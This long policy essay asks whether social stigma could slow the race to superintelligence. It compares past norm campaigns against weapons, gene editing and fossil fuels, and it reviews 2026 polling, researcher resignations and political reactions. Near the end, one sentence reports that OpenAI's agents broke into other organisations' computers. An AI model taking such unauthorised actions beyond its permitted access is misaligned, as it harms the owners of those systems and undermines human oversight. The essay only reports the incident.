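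Miller's second critic also wanted to concentrate on the leaders. He cited Lady Constance Lytton, an early British feminist who described the policemen and prison guards who opposed her movement as good people and blamed those above them. He also warned against calling people evil while most of the public still accepts what they do. Where most people are vegetarian, he argued, disapproval deters people from eating meat, but elsewhere bystanders often side with the person eating meat against the person shouting at them. Miller replied that most people already worry about AI, so the time for stigma had come.

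Even a carefully targeted stigma would affect people who had done nothing wrong. Goffman reprinted a letter from a 12-year-old girl whose classmates' mothers wouldn't let them play with her because her father had been in prison. Miller predicted in an essay that spouses would divorce AI researchers and that nurseries would turn away the researchers' children. He wasn't recommending this, but a campaigner who encourages disgrace has little control over who suffers it.

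Stigma is also hard to remove. Goffman observed that someone who corrects a failing often doesn't become normal in other people's eyes, but becomes known for having once had it. Unlike a fine, which ends once it is paid, stigma might follow a former frontier researcher indefinitely. This would be unjust to engineers who resigned on principle, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic. A campaign to get more engineers to leave would have to make sure that leaving removed the stigma.

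## Has stigma stopped a dangerous technology before?

Campaigners have tried to discredit weapons, medical techniques and whole industries, with very different results. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, drew a general pattern from earlier research on such campaigns. In their account, a norm spreads among states in three stages:

1. **Emergence.** Campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt the norm, usually with strong movements behind them at home.
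2. **Cascade.** Once enough governments have joined, others follow quickly, often with no pressure from their own citizens. Their leaders want other states to accept them and think well of them.
3. **Internalisation.** The norm becomes so familiar that hardly anyone argues about it, as with the immunity of medical staff in war.

Women's suffrage followed this pattern. Twenty countries gave women the vote in the 82 years from the Seneca Falls convention of 1848 to 1930, and about 48 more did so in the next 20 years. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade rarely begins before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, and that many norms never get that far.

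A third of today's states would be about 65. But it also matters which states they are, because the norm can't achieve its purpose without certain critical ones. France and Britain were critical to the campaign against landmines because they manufactured the weapons. For superintelligence, the critical states are the United States and China, and 65 other governments could condemn the race without slowing it much.

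Norms also spread more easily when they are clear and specific, resemble norms that people already hold, and protect innocent people from bodily harm that has an obvious cause. Opponents of female circumcision made little progress until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women. The temperance movement never reached the tipping point, although many of the same people had campaigned successfully for women's votes.

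### Chemical weapons

German troops released chlorine gas near Ypres in April 1915, and both sides used gas heavily for the rest of the First World War. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but not its manufacture, and the great powers kept large stocks. They did not use gas against one another on the battlefield in the Second World War, although Japan used it in China and Germany murdered millions of people with it in death camps.

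Price and Tannenwald argue in *Norms and Deterrence* that norms played a part in this restraint, and that the usual explanation, deterrence through the threat of retaliation in kind, is inadequate. According to Finnemore and Sikkink, Richard Price doesn't think gas is any more terrible than other weapons, and stresses its association with poison, which was already forbidden. He also thinks history mattered more than law. In *Segment from Rules of Engagement*, from the American history programme BackStory, he explained that the public grew used to pictures of civilians killed by bombs but never to pictures of civilians choking on gas.

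The law was slow to catch up. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans possession as well as use and provides for inspections. The United States, the last country with a declared stockpile, finished destroying it in July 2023, nearly a century after the Geneva Protocol.

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. *Taboo or Not Taboo* (Price, 2013) argued that the attack had reinforced the taboo on chemical weapons, because both sides in the war denied responsibility and the public outcry was widespread. Syria soon joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. E-International Relations' *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* gives reasons to doubt that the taboo was reinforced: the Western powers never carried out the military strikes they had discussed, prosecutions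 looked unlikely, and chemical attacks continued. Carnegie Council's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of Chemical Weapons* points out that armies have used chemical weapons in almost every decade since their invention.

The Syrian government's denials show that it expected to lose standing if it admitted using gas, but that expectation didn't stop it from using gas. It surrendered its stockpile under the threat of American bombing, so stigma alone doesn't explain the surrender.

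### Nuclear weapons

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945. Yet in 1955 President Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use nuclear weapons against military targets, just as one would use a bullet. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005) describes how uses that some American officials once thought plausible, such as battlefield strikes in limited wars, became practically unthinkable. The stigma came to cover all nuclear weapons, however small. Tannenwald attributes it to a worldwide grassroots movement, Cold War power politics and the efforts of states without nuclear weapons.

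Fear of retaliation is the obvious alternative to stigma as an explanation for why nuclear weapons haven't been used in war since 1945. Tannenwald (1999, *The Nuclear Taboo*) calls that explanation either wrong or incomplete. The United States was the only nuclear power until 1949, and it later lost a war in Vietnam without using the bomb, though its enemy had no nuclear weapons. But North Vietnam had nuclear-armed allies, so fear of retaliation could still explain American restraint in that war.

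The taboo on nuclear weapons covers only their use. The world's stockpile grew to about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s, even as the taboo took hold. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, and none of them has joined the treaty banning the weapons, which came into force in 2021. This is a poor precedent for campaigners who want to stop superintelligence from being built at all. If Hunter Ash is right that building a superintelligence and using it are the same act, a taboo on use alone would come too late.

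### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

Several researchers have tested the nuclear taboo with survey experiments, in which they give people an invented news story, vary one detail at random and compare the answers. In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) told Americans that al-Qaeda was building a nuclear bomb in Syria, and that the United States could destroy the site with conventional or nuclear weapons, killing the same number of civilians either way. About 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike when both kinds were equally likely to work, and just over half preferred it when it was twice as likely to work. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons and mainly considers their military usefulness.

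Sagan and Valentino tried a harsher scenario in 2017. In it, Iran attacks an American aircraft carrier, the United States invades, and the invasion stalls. Respondents had to choose between fighting on, at the cost of 20,000 more American soldiers, and dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender:

| Option offered instead of fighting on | Share who preferred it |
|---|---|
| Nuclear strike killing 100,000 civilians | 56% |
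| Nuclear strike killing 2 million civilians | 48% |
| Conventional bombing killing 100,000 civilians | 67% |

The 11-point gap in support between the conventional and nuclear attacks that kill 100,000 people roughly measures how much Americans object to nuclear weapons in themselves. The gap is real but far too small to count as a taboo. Raising the death toll twentyfold reduced support by only eight points.

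In a later study, Schwartz (2024) reached a similar conclusion. He asked people in the United States and India about attacks on countries or terrorist groups without nuclear weapons, and varied which country carried them out. As he explained in Lawfare, they supported nuclear strikes by allied or partner countries no less than strikes by their own. Between 37 and 54 per cent supported nuclear use by a foreign country, which suggests that many did not hold the taboo as a universal rule.

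Critics object that the surveys' invented scenarios leave out real politics. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) fault the earlier experiments for this and built their own around Donald Trump's remarks on nuclear weapons during the 2016 election. *Nuclear Shibboleths* disputes the theory behind the surveys. Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing* adds that foreign policy experts would probably speak out against a real proposal to use the bomb, but nobody does in Sagan and Valentino's scenario. The taboo may therefore be much stronger among generals and officials than among voters.

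That would be good news for nuclear restraint, but less so for Tegmark's plan, which relies on public disapproval to move politicians. Most Americans may oppose a race to superintelligence when pollsters ask in the abstract, but the nuclear experiments suggest that many would change their minds if told that China was about to win.

### Landmines

Anti-personnel mines keep killing farmers and children long after a war ends. In the 1990s a coalition of charities and medium-sized states campaigned to ban them, using pictures of maimed civilians. By May 1997, 60 states supported a ban, about a third of the world's total. More than 120 signed the treaty in Ottawa that December. This was one of the fastest spreads of an international norm on record, though the United States, Russia and China did not sign.

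Petrova argues that opposition from great powers can help a new norm spread, as it did with landmines and then cluster munitions. The norm against landmines also affected governments that rejected the treaty banning them. Finnemore and Sikkink noticed that the United States felt obliged to explain why it still needed mines in South Korea, which would have been unnecessary if nobody disapproved of them. Members of the treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines.

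Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine led some members to leave the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending its membership, although the treaty has no provision for that. All six countries border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid very large numbers of mines in Ukraine.

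Only a small fraction of the members left, and around 160 countries remain. But those that left were the ones with the most use for mines. Before 2022, they had found it easy to condemn a weapon they didn't expect to need. A norm against superintelligence would face this kind of pressure from the beginning, because governments already think a rival might gain a great deal by breaking it.

### Biological weapons

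In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972 and came into force in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction, but it had no inspectors.

The Soviet Union was one of the three governments that held the official documents of the Biological Weapons Convention. Around the time it signed, it began a huge expansion of its own weapons programme, partly hidden inside a civilian drug organisation called Biopreparat, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 a military plant in Sverdlovsk leaked anthrax that killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992.

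Stigma gave the Soviet government a reason to hide its biological weapons programme, but it didn't persuade the government to stop or keep scientists away. Ken Alibek, one of Biopreparat's leaders, later said that officials had told him the Americans were secretly doing the same. An AI researcher who believes that China will build a superintelligence anyway has a similar excuse.

The same norm worked better when backed by inspections. Finnemore and Sikkink write that, after the 1991 Gulf War, existing rules on biological and chemical weapons allowed governments to coordinate sanctions on Iraq and impose intrusive inspections. Stigma helped governments agree to act, but inspectors were still needed to find the weapons.

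### Gene-edited babies

Heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way that its descendants will inherit, is the technology most similar to human cloning, Tegmark's favourite example. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that using it in patients would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was broad agreement in society. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* sets almost the same two conditions for developing superintelligence.

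Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. More than 100 Chinese scientists condemned the experiment within a day or so, and his university dismissed him. In December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. China then made implanting edited embryos a crime.

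The reaction to He Jiankui's gene editing is the best precedent for stigma working quickly, and it began before there were any victims. It worked partly because his fellow scientists condemned him. They control the journals, grants and jobs that a biologist needs, so they had the power that Link and Phelan say stigma requires. AI researchers need none of these things and can earn far more in a company than in a university, so their colleagues elsewhere have less power over them.

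The stigma did not deter He, and the world learned about his experiment mainly because he wanted to be famous for it. The stigma may also be weakening. In October 2025 Preventive, a San Francisco company whose investors include Brian Armstrong, co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, announced that it had raised $30 million to research embryo editing. The company said it would find out whether the technique was safe before using it.

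### Fossil fuels and tobacco

Fossil fuels have billions of paying customers, whereas weapons and embryo editing had few when campaigners attacked them. In 2012 the climate group 350.org began asking universities, churches and pension funds to sell their shares in coal, oil and gas companies. Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury (2013) examined earlier campaigns to predict how this one would turn out in *Stranded assets and the fossil fuel divestment campaign*, an Oxford University study funded by the environmental group WWF-UK.

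They expected the direct effect on the companies to be small. University endowments and public pension funds held about $12 trillion, of which at most $600 billion was in oil and gas shares. If the funds sold those shares, investors who didn't mind fossil fuels would buy them. In three decades, only about 80 of more than 1,000 comparable institutions had sold substantial holdings in tobacco companies. They had sold about $5 billion of shares, or 1 per cent of what the big tobacco companies were worth in 2013. Those companies' market value had grown by nearly 15 per cent a year since 1995, more than tenfold in total.

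Lenders may be more vulnerable to campaigners because a few large banks provide much of the money and borrowers can't always replace them. American banks cut their lending to South Africa in the 1980s, partly under pressure from the campaign against apartheid. The share of the country's foreign debt due within a year rose from 56 per cent in 1982 to 82 per cent in 1986. But several other countries had debt crises at the time, so it isn't clear how much the campaign contributed.

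Ansar and colleagues thought stigma could do much more damage through politics. In almost every campaign they studied, including those over tobacco, apartheid and Sudan, the campaigners had won restrictive laws. This is good evidence for the middle step of Tegmark's theory, that stigma leads to legislation. But the tobacco laws imposed taxes and restrictions, and almost no country has outlawed tobacco. Ansar and colleagues predicted that a campaign to ban drilling would fail for similar reasons. They also pointed out that the Western oil companies most exposed to public opinion are small compared with state-owned companies such as Saudi Aramco.

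The fossil fuel divestment campaign grew far larger after 2013. By 2023, about 1,600 institutions with some $40 trillion in assets had promised some form of divestment. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels still reached a record in 2024. They might have been higher without the campaign, but it did not stop the industry.

Ansar and colleagues also found that stigma affects companies unevenly. A few become scapegoats, often those that say one thing and do another, while others escape by distancing themselves from the category. An AI company could escape the same way by calling its next model an assistant while a rival keeps using the word "superintelligence".

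### How governments respond to stigma

The Soviet Union hid its programme, Syria denied its attacks, and the Baltic states left their treaty openly. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, applied Goffman's ideas about disgraced individuals to states and found three main ways that states respond to stigma. Her examples concern governments' general conduct or reputation, but a government building a forbidden technology has the same choices.

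Germany accepted its stigma after 1945. Its leaders gradually acknowledged Nazi crimes, tied the country to European institutions and limited its armed forces. Over several decades this restored Germany's standing and eventually changed what other Europeans expected of a respectable state.

When the far-right Freedom Party joined Austria's government in 2000, the other 14 members of the European Union froze bilateral relations with the country. Austrian leaders accepted the democratic standard but rejected the stigma, insisting that their country was as democratic as its critics. Smaller member states began to worry about interference in their own elections, and the 14 lifted the sanctions after seven months with the party still in government.

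Cuba turned the stigma of American hostility into a source of pride. It presented itself as the leader of resistance to the United States and won admirers across Latin America. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the American embargo by 187 votes to three, which made the United States look like the offender.

Adler-Nissen concludes that stigma works only if its target shares the norm behind it and respects those imposing it. Powerful states may ignore it. *Stigmatisation in international relations*, a thesis on Russia and the West, adds a fourth response, evasion. The Soviet biological weapons programme is an example. Many countries treated Russia as an aggressor after it annexed Crimea in 2014, but *When Stigmatization Fails* finds that they did not build a committed enough coalition or impose high enough costs to deter the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

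These findings are awkward for a campaign against superintelligence, because the two states that matter most, the United States and China, are also the two most able to ignore criticism. Trump's promise to the United Nations to encourage superintelligence is close to Cuba's approach of taking pride in what others condemn. China might prefer Austria's approach, agreeing that AI must stay under human control, as Xi already says, and denying that anything its companies were building broke that rule.

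### Comparing the cases with superintelligence

Five features help to explain why stigma changed conduct in some cases much more than in others.

| Case | Clear line? | Visible breach? | Substitutes? | Military value | Commercial value | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Yes | Usually, though users deny it | Yes | Modest | None | Use is rare; states destroyed declared stocks |
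| Nuclear use | Yes | Immediately | For most targets | High | None | No use since 1945, but nine states have the bomb |
| Landmines | Yes | Yes, in time | Some | Modest, but high near Russia | Small | Most states gave them up; five later left |
| Biological weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Doubtful | None | Open programmes ended; a huge secret one grew |
| Gene-edited babies | Yes | Only if someone talks | Usually | None | Small so far | One known offender, whom a court imprisoned |
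| Fossil fuels | No | Not applicable | Few in 2013, more now | High | Enormous | Some new laws; emissions kept rising |
| Superintelligence | No | Partly | Some | Potentially decisive | Enormous | |

**A clear line.** Superintelligence has no clear line around it, and in this it resembles fossil fuels, one of the cases where stigma failed. It is clear what counts as using gas in war or implanting an edited embryo. But companies approach superintelligence gradually, and the definitions in the proposed laws differ on whether a 2026 model already counts. A limit on computing power, such as the draft treaty's 10²⁴ operations, would be clear but arbitrary. That needn't prevent a stigma, since on Price's account the line around chemical weapons is somewhat arbitrary too. The greater difficulty is that people already associated gas with poison, whereas nobody feels disgust at a number of arithmetic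 operations.

**A visible breach.** Work on superintelligence would be harder to detect than a nuclear explosion, which is impossible to hide, but easier to detect than a biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union secretly kept going for about two decades. Large data centres are easier to find than laboratories, but seeing what the chips inside are doing is much harder. Visible harm also helps campaigners. The gas attacks at Ypres, the ruins of Hiroshima and the victims of landmines gave them evidence that anyone could understand. Nobody has been hurt by a superintelligence, and if the campaigners are right about the danger, the first clear example might come too late to act on. The reaction to He Jiankui's gene-edited babies shows that people can condemn something before it does much harm, but his fellow experts led that reaction, and AI experts are divided.

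**Available substitutes.** Superintelligence has substitutes for many uses, and this is where it most resembles the cases in which stigma worked. Armies that gave up gas still had explosives, and most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead of edited. Hospitals and businesses could keep using today's AI and develop specialised tools. That would satisfy many customers, but for a government or company that wants to be more powerful than its rivals, the only substitute is a guarantee that nobody else will have superintelligence.

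In military value, superintelligence resembles the technologies that stigma failed to stop, and may be harder to stigmatise than any of them. Governments gave up chemical and biological weapons partly because generals found them unreliable, and the countries that left the landmine treaty did so when mines became more useful to them. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since they are enormously powerful yet nobody has used them in war for 81 years. But they deter attack without being used. States can therefore get much of their value while respecting the taboo, whereas a state that respected a taboo on building superintelligence would get none of its military value.

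**Commercial value.** Superintelligence again resembles the cases where stigma failed. An anti-personnel mine can cost as little as $3, and no large industry depended on selling them. Tobacco companies are still worth a combined $500 billion after decades of disgrace, and Anthropic alone hopes to be worth four times as much. But AI companies are more exposed to investors' disapproval. When a pension fund sells its tobacco shares, another investor buys them and the company loses nothing. Frontier AI companies are still selling new shares to pay for their data centres, so they would have less to spend if enough investors refused to buy. However, Anthropic already holds more cash than it hopes to raise from its listing.

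## Is the pursuit of superintelligence becoming stigmatised?

By late 2026, most Americans were telling pollsters that they didn't want superintelligence until it was safe, and several people who had helped build AI had publicly called the race reckless, but the companies kept racing. Public opinion, the social standing of the work, and the conduct of companies and states are separate kinds of evidence that are easily confused. A poll can measure disapproval, but by Link and Phelan's definition there is no stigma until people lose status and opportunities because of that disapproval.

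### What people tell pollsters

Tegmark's figures come from a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its October 2025 statement. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI" (systems that significantly exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) and read that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 64 per cent opposed developing it under current conditions. Transformer reported that this included 30 per cent who thought nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent wanted companies to go ahead in the normal way or faster, and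 the firm classed a further 16 per cent as ambiguous.

Hardin quotes Tegmark as saying that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that only 5 per cent wanted companies to develop such systems "as quickly as possible". Tegmark counted everyone else as an opponent of the race, including the 11 per cent who would leave development to normal business and the people with no clear view. The poll supports a figure of only 64 per cent. If one objector in 50 would change their vote over the issue, as assumed earlier, a politician who defended the race would lose about 1.3 per cent of the vote, not 1.9.

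Pollsters asked Americans about AI repeatedly in 2026. In June, the AI Policy Institute gave 1,007 likely voters a series of forced choices, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the AI pause bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, and Common Dreams published the results on 9 September in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*. Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults over four days ending on 20 September, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. At the end of September, Bryson Gillette surveyed 1,000 registered voters, defining superintelligent AI as smarter than humans at nearly everything, according to Mousicos's *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (2026). A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC followed in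 October, and the Los Angeles Times covered it in *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

| Pollster and date | What people were asked about | Stricter answer | Looser answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or only once safe | 16% in the normal way or faster |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or no regulation | 63% ban | 17% no regulation |
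| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | A temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban | 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | The pause and ban in the Sanders bill | 68% support | 25% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Slowing AI development | 55% a good thing | 13% a bad thing |
| Bryson Gillette, September 2026 | Companies building superintelligent AI | 58% oppose | |
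| AP-NORC, October 2026 | The pace of AI development | 64% too fast | 27% about right, 8% too slow |

The AI Policy Institute's two rows come from the same people on the same two days. The ban it asked about would have stopped all systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe. Support for the ban dropped by 42 points when the alternative changed from no rules to mandatory standards. So someone who backs a ban in a yes-or-no poll, like the one by Data for Progress, may only be objecting to having no rules.

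Support for prohibition may be higher than 21 per cent. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they could demonstrate control of it. The standards offered included guardrails to stop AI evading human control. Nobody can currently demonstrate control of a superintelligence, so many of these voters were choosing something close to the licence that Tegmark described to Dean Ball, whether or not they would call it a ban.

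Competition with China also complicates the answers. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent said developing AI safely was more important, against 23 per cent who chose keeping the United States ahead. CBS and YouGov, who interviewed 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, let people hold both views. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most respondents thought the country had to develop AI faster than China. They also wanted to slow its development, though very few wanted to stop it completely.

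These numbers have moved strikingly little. In September 2023, two years before the Statement on Superintelligence, 63 per cent of voters already wanted regulation that actively prevented superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* In May 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 71 per cent thought AI was developing too fast. AP-NORC's figure in October, after accidents over the summer and warnings in September, was 64 per cent. The pollsters used different methods, so the gap doesn't prove that opinion softened, but it doesn't suggest a surge either. Reuters and Ipsos have asked repeatedly since March whether AI is having a negative effect on society. The share who said yes rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent in September, a change that could easily be chance in samples of this size.

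Some of the unease about AI is about things other than superintelligence. In an October poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos, 57 per cent of Americans called AI bad for society, yet 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65 per cent a high risk of it eliminating many jobs. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, though that is still a large share. This matters because the campaign to stigmatise superintelligence is supposed to have a narrow target. A lorry driver who hates the thought of self-driving lorries counts as an AI pessimist, but Tegmark disagrees with that driver about self-driving lorries.

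A gap has also appeared between the parties over how serious the risks of AI are. According to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53 per cent of Democrats but only 29 per cent of Republicans called them very serious in September. Yet a clear majority of Republicans supported the Sanders bill in the Data for Progress poll. The parties therefore agree more about remedies than about the danger, which is odd and may not last.

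### How insiders talk about the work

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic in a thread on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* quotes his claim that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and admit their fear in private.

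Like the first guest to object at the dinner party described earlier, Coxon spoke up and others then agreed. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, agreed that many researchers believed they were building something that could kill everyone. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI called the current pace "frankly terrifying". The thread drew more than 125 million views.

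All of this is strong evidence of fear inside the laboratories, but much weaker evidence of stigma. Hubinger wrote as a current employee and added that Anthropic was "trying its best". Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He worried about what the pressure to win would do later. He accused the companies of hubris, but addressed his former colleagues as people who might be persuaded.

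Few insiders have gone as far as those who endorsed the Sanders bill. A milder letter, which asked the government for tools to control the pace of frontier AI development, attracted more than 1,300 signatures from the same workforce, according to Townhall. Bryson Gillette's 2025 poll offers limited evidence about the culture these people work in. Among respondents who worked in AI, 52 per cent supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group. An even larger share of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both, and the subsample was probably small.

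The harshest public judgement was of a single company, Anthropic. On 18 November the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling it "not a safe AI company", on the grounds that it warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its pledge to pause. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026), signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, Max Tegmark and Steven Pinker, along with some accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* reported more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November.

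This looks more like stigma than anything else that happened in 2026, because it attaches a discrediting label to a named company. But Pinker thinks the fear of extinction is misguided and accelerationists want the race to speed up, so they can't have signed because they find the pursuit of superintelligence shameful. They can agree, though, that Anthropic says one thing and does another. Ansar and colleagues found that companies like this often become the scapegoats in divestment campaigns. The same charge can't be made against a competitor that never promised to pause.

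In late November, a few days after Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, also warned that humanity could lose control of a system "1,000 times smarter" than people. He wrote that nobody should accept a handover of society to AI, and that the industry should question the assumption that superintelligence is inevitable. This departed from what Tegmark had said chief executives tell him in private, which is that it more or less is inevitable. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, noted that Wang, who runs a division called Superintelligence Labs, did not say that Meta would slow down or that the government should make it do so, Common Dreams reported.

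The name of Wang's division at Meta may be the best single indicator of how the pursuit of superintelligence is regarded, because it includes the word "superintelligence". Altman has also called OpenAI a superintelligence research company. Tobacco companies don't advertise how much nicotine they hope to deliver, but AI executives still use the word "superintelligence" as a boast.

### Releases and recruits

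The companies' conduct has changed less than their language. Google's four Gemini 4 releases all came after Coxon's resignation. In mid-November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, which the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). The two exceptions were the model OpenAI held back and Anthropic's six-week training delay, and fear of the systems explains both at least as well as fear of disgrace does.

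Under Miller's version of the theory, stigma should affect recruitment first, but there are only anecdotes. Jonathan Richard Schwarz, who left DeepMind after seven years, turned down offers from other AI companies. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his shares would have started to vest, so objecting cost him money. Rising salaries wouldn't show that the work had become shameful, because rivals were already bidding nine-figure sums for researchers in 2025, when the work was at its most glamorous.

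Young people's attitudes matter more here than the general public's, because the next recruits will come from among them. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' views of AI had worsened after improving for two years, and that young adults' views had worsened most. In the ABC poll, 65 per cent of people under 30 called AI bad for society, against 53 per cent of those aged 40 and over. The AI Policy Institute found the reverse in June, when 41 per cent of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited, compared with 73 per cent of those over 65. The polls asked different questions, and young people may also be changing their minds. A gifted programmer who dislikes AI might still accept a job at OpenAI.

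### The November elections

In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter guardrails on AI, according to *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* (Eastland, 2026). The November 2026 midterm elections tested whether that preference would change how people voted, the weakest step in Tegmark's theory.

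Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the 2026 midterms. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026) reported that candidates of both parties had campaigned on AI, but mostly on lost jobs, electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* judged that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also reported that the industry's campaign groups did poorly and groups favouring safety did well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

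The poor results of the industry's groups are the best evidence so far that disapproval can have consequences. Sanders had complained in September that AI companies were spending tens of millions of dollars on the campaign, and if the money achieved little, other politicians may be less afraid of it next time. However, Democrats won almost everywhere that year, so a group could have lost by backing Republicans, whatever voters thought of AI. Transformer's publisher has also taken money from the Future of Life Institute, though Transformer's finding that AI decided few votes does little to help campaigners.

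### "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in"

On 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that he would not stifle something bigger than the Industrial Revolution and that his administration would encourage superintelligence. He also said he had ordered officials to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government documents, because the word artificial "makes it sound fake". According to Common Dreams, he apparently did not know the term already had a specific meaning.

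Whatever Trump intended, the order makes the campaigners' work harder. If an official document calls a program that sorts tax returns a super intelligence, opponents can accuse a politician who wants to ban superintelligence of wanting to ban that program. The new usage has already spread to some of Trump's supporters. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, writes in Townhall about "SI" that Americans distrust, and a few paragraphs later about "SI" that has solved open problems in mathematics and could cure cancer. Anyone who learns the word from him will think that superintelligence exists and is useful. The confusion could also spread hostility from superintelligence to ordinary AI tools that Tegmark wants to protect.

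In his column, Thayer accepts that the public's distrust is justified and calls the race towards recursive self-improvement something that "no American consumer asked for". He wants each developer to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve customers. He does not want to halt superintelligence, partly because of China. So an ally of the president disparaged the process that many critics fear most, while still using the word "superintelligence" for something good. Recursive self-improvement may be easier to discredit than superintelligence, since it has no pleasant associations and the Sanders bill already targets it.

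Trump softened his position within a week of his speech. Earlier that month he had dismissed fears of doom as a hoax, but on 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with nearly two dozen technology executives and endorsed outside audits. Eastland connects the change to the approaching elections, and Trump had evidently noticed that AI could hurt him politically. In October AP-NORC found that 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of how he was handling it.

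But Trump responded by inviting AI executives to lunch, calling them "the most brilliant people in the world" and telling reporters that Amodei "has been fantastic". If they had become disreputable, he would have kept his distance with an election five weeks away. Eastland thought the pictures might give Trump's opponents ammunition, and perhaps they did, but Trump was plainly not ashamed to be in them.

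### Fear or disgrace?

Events explain nearly everything that changed in 2026 more simply than stigma does. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers, AI solved famous problems in mathematics, and the people who build it said it might kill everyone. An essayist in The Intrinsic Perspective (2026), who had been sceptical about how far AI would go, gave reasons of this kind when he changed his mind in September. He now wants voters and their representatives to take control from the companies at once. He uses the language of stigma when he writes of "anti-human cult-like forces" behind the race, but events persuaded him, and his contempt arose along with his alarm.

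Fear and disgrace are likely to lead to different outcomes. Frightened people want protection, and they may want it from the experts who frightened them. Amodei's warnings, for example, got him a private dinner with the president. Fear can also fade if a year passes without an accident, whereas a stigma can outlast the events that caused it. But fear may be enough to get a law passed.

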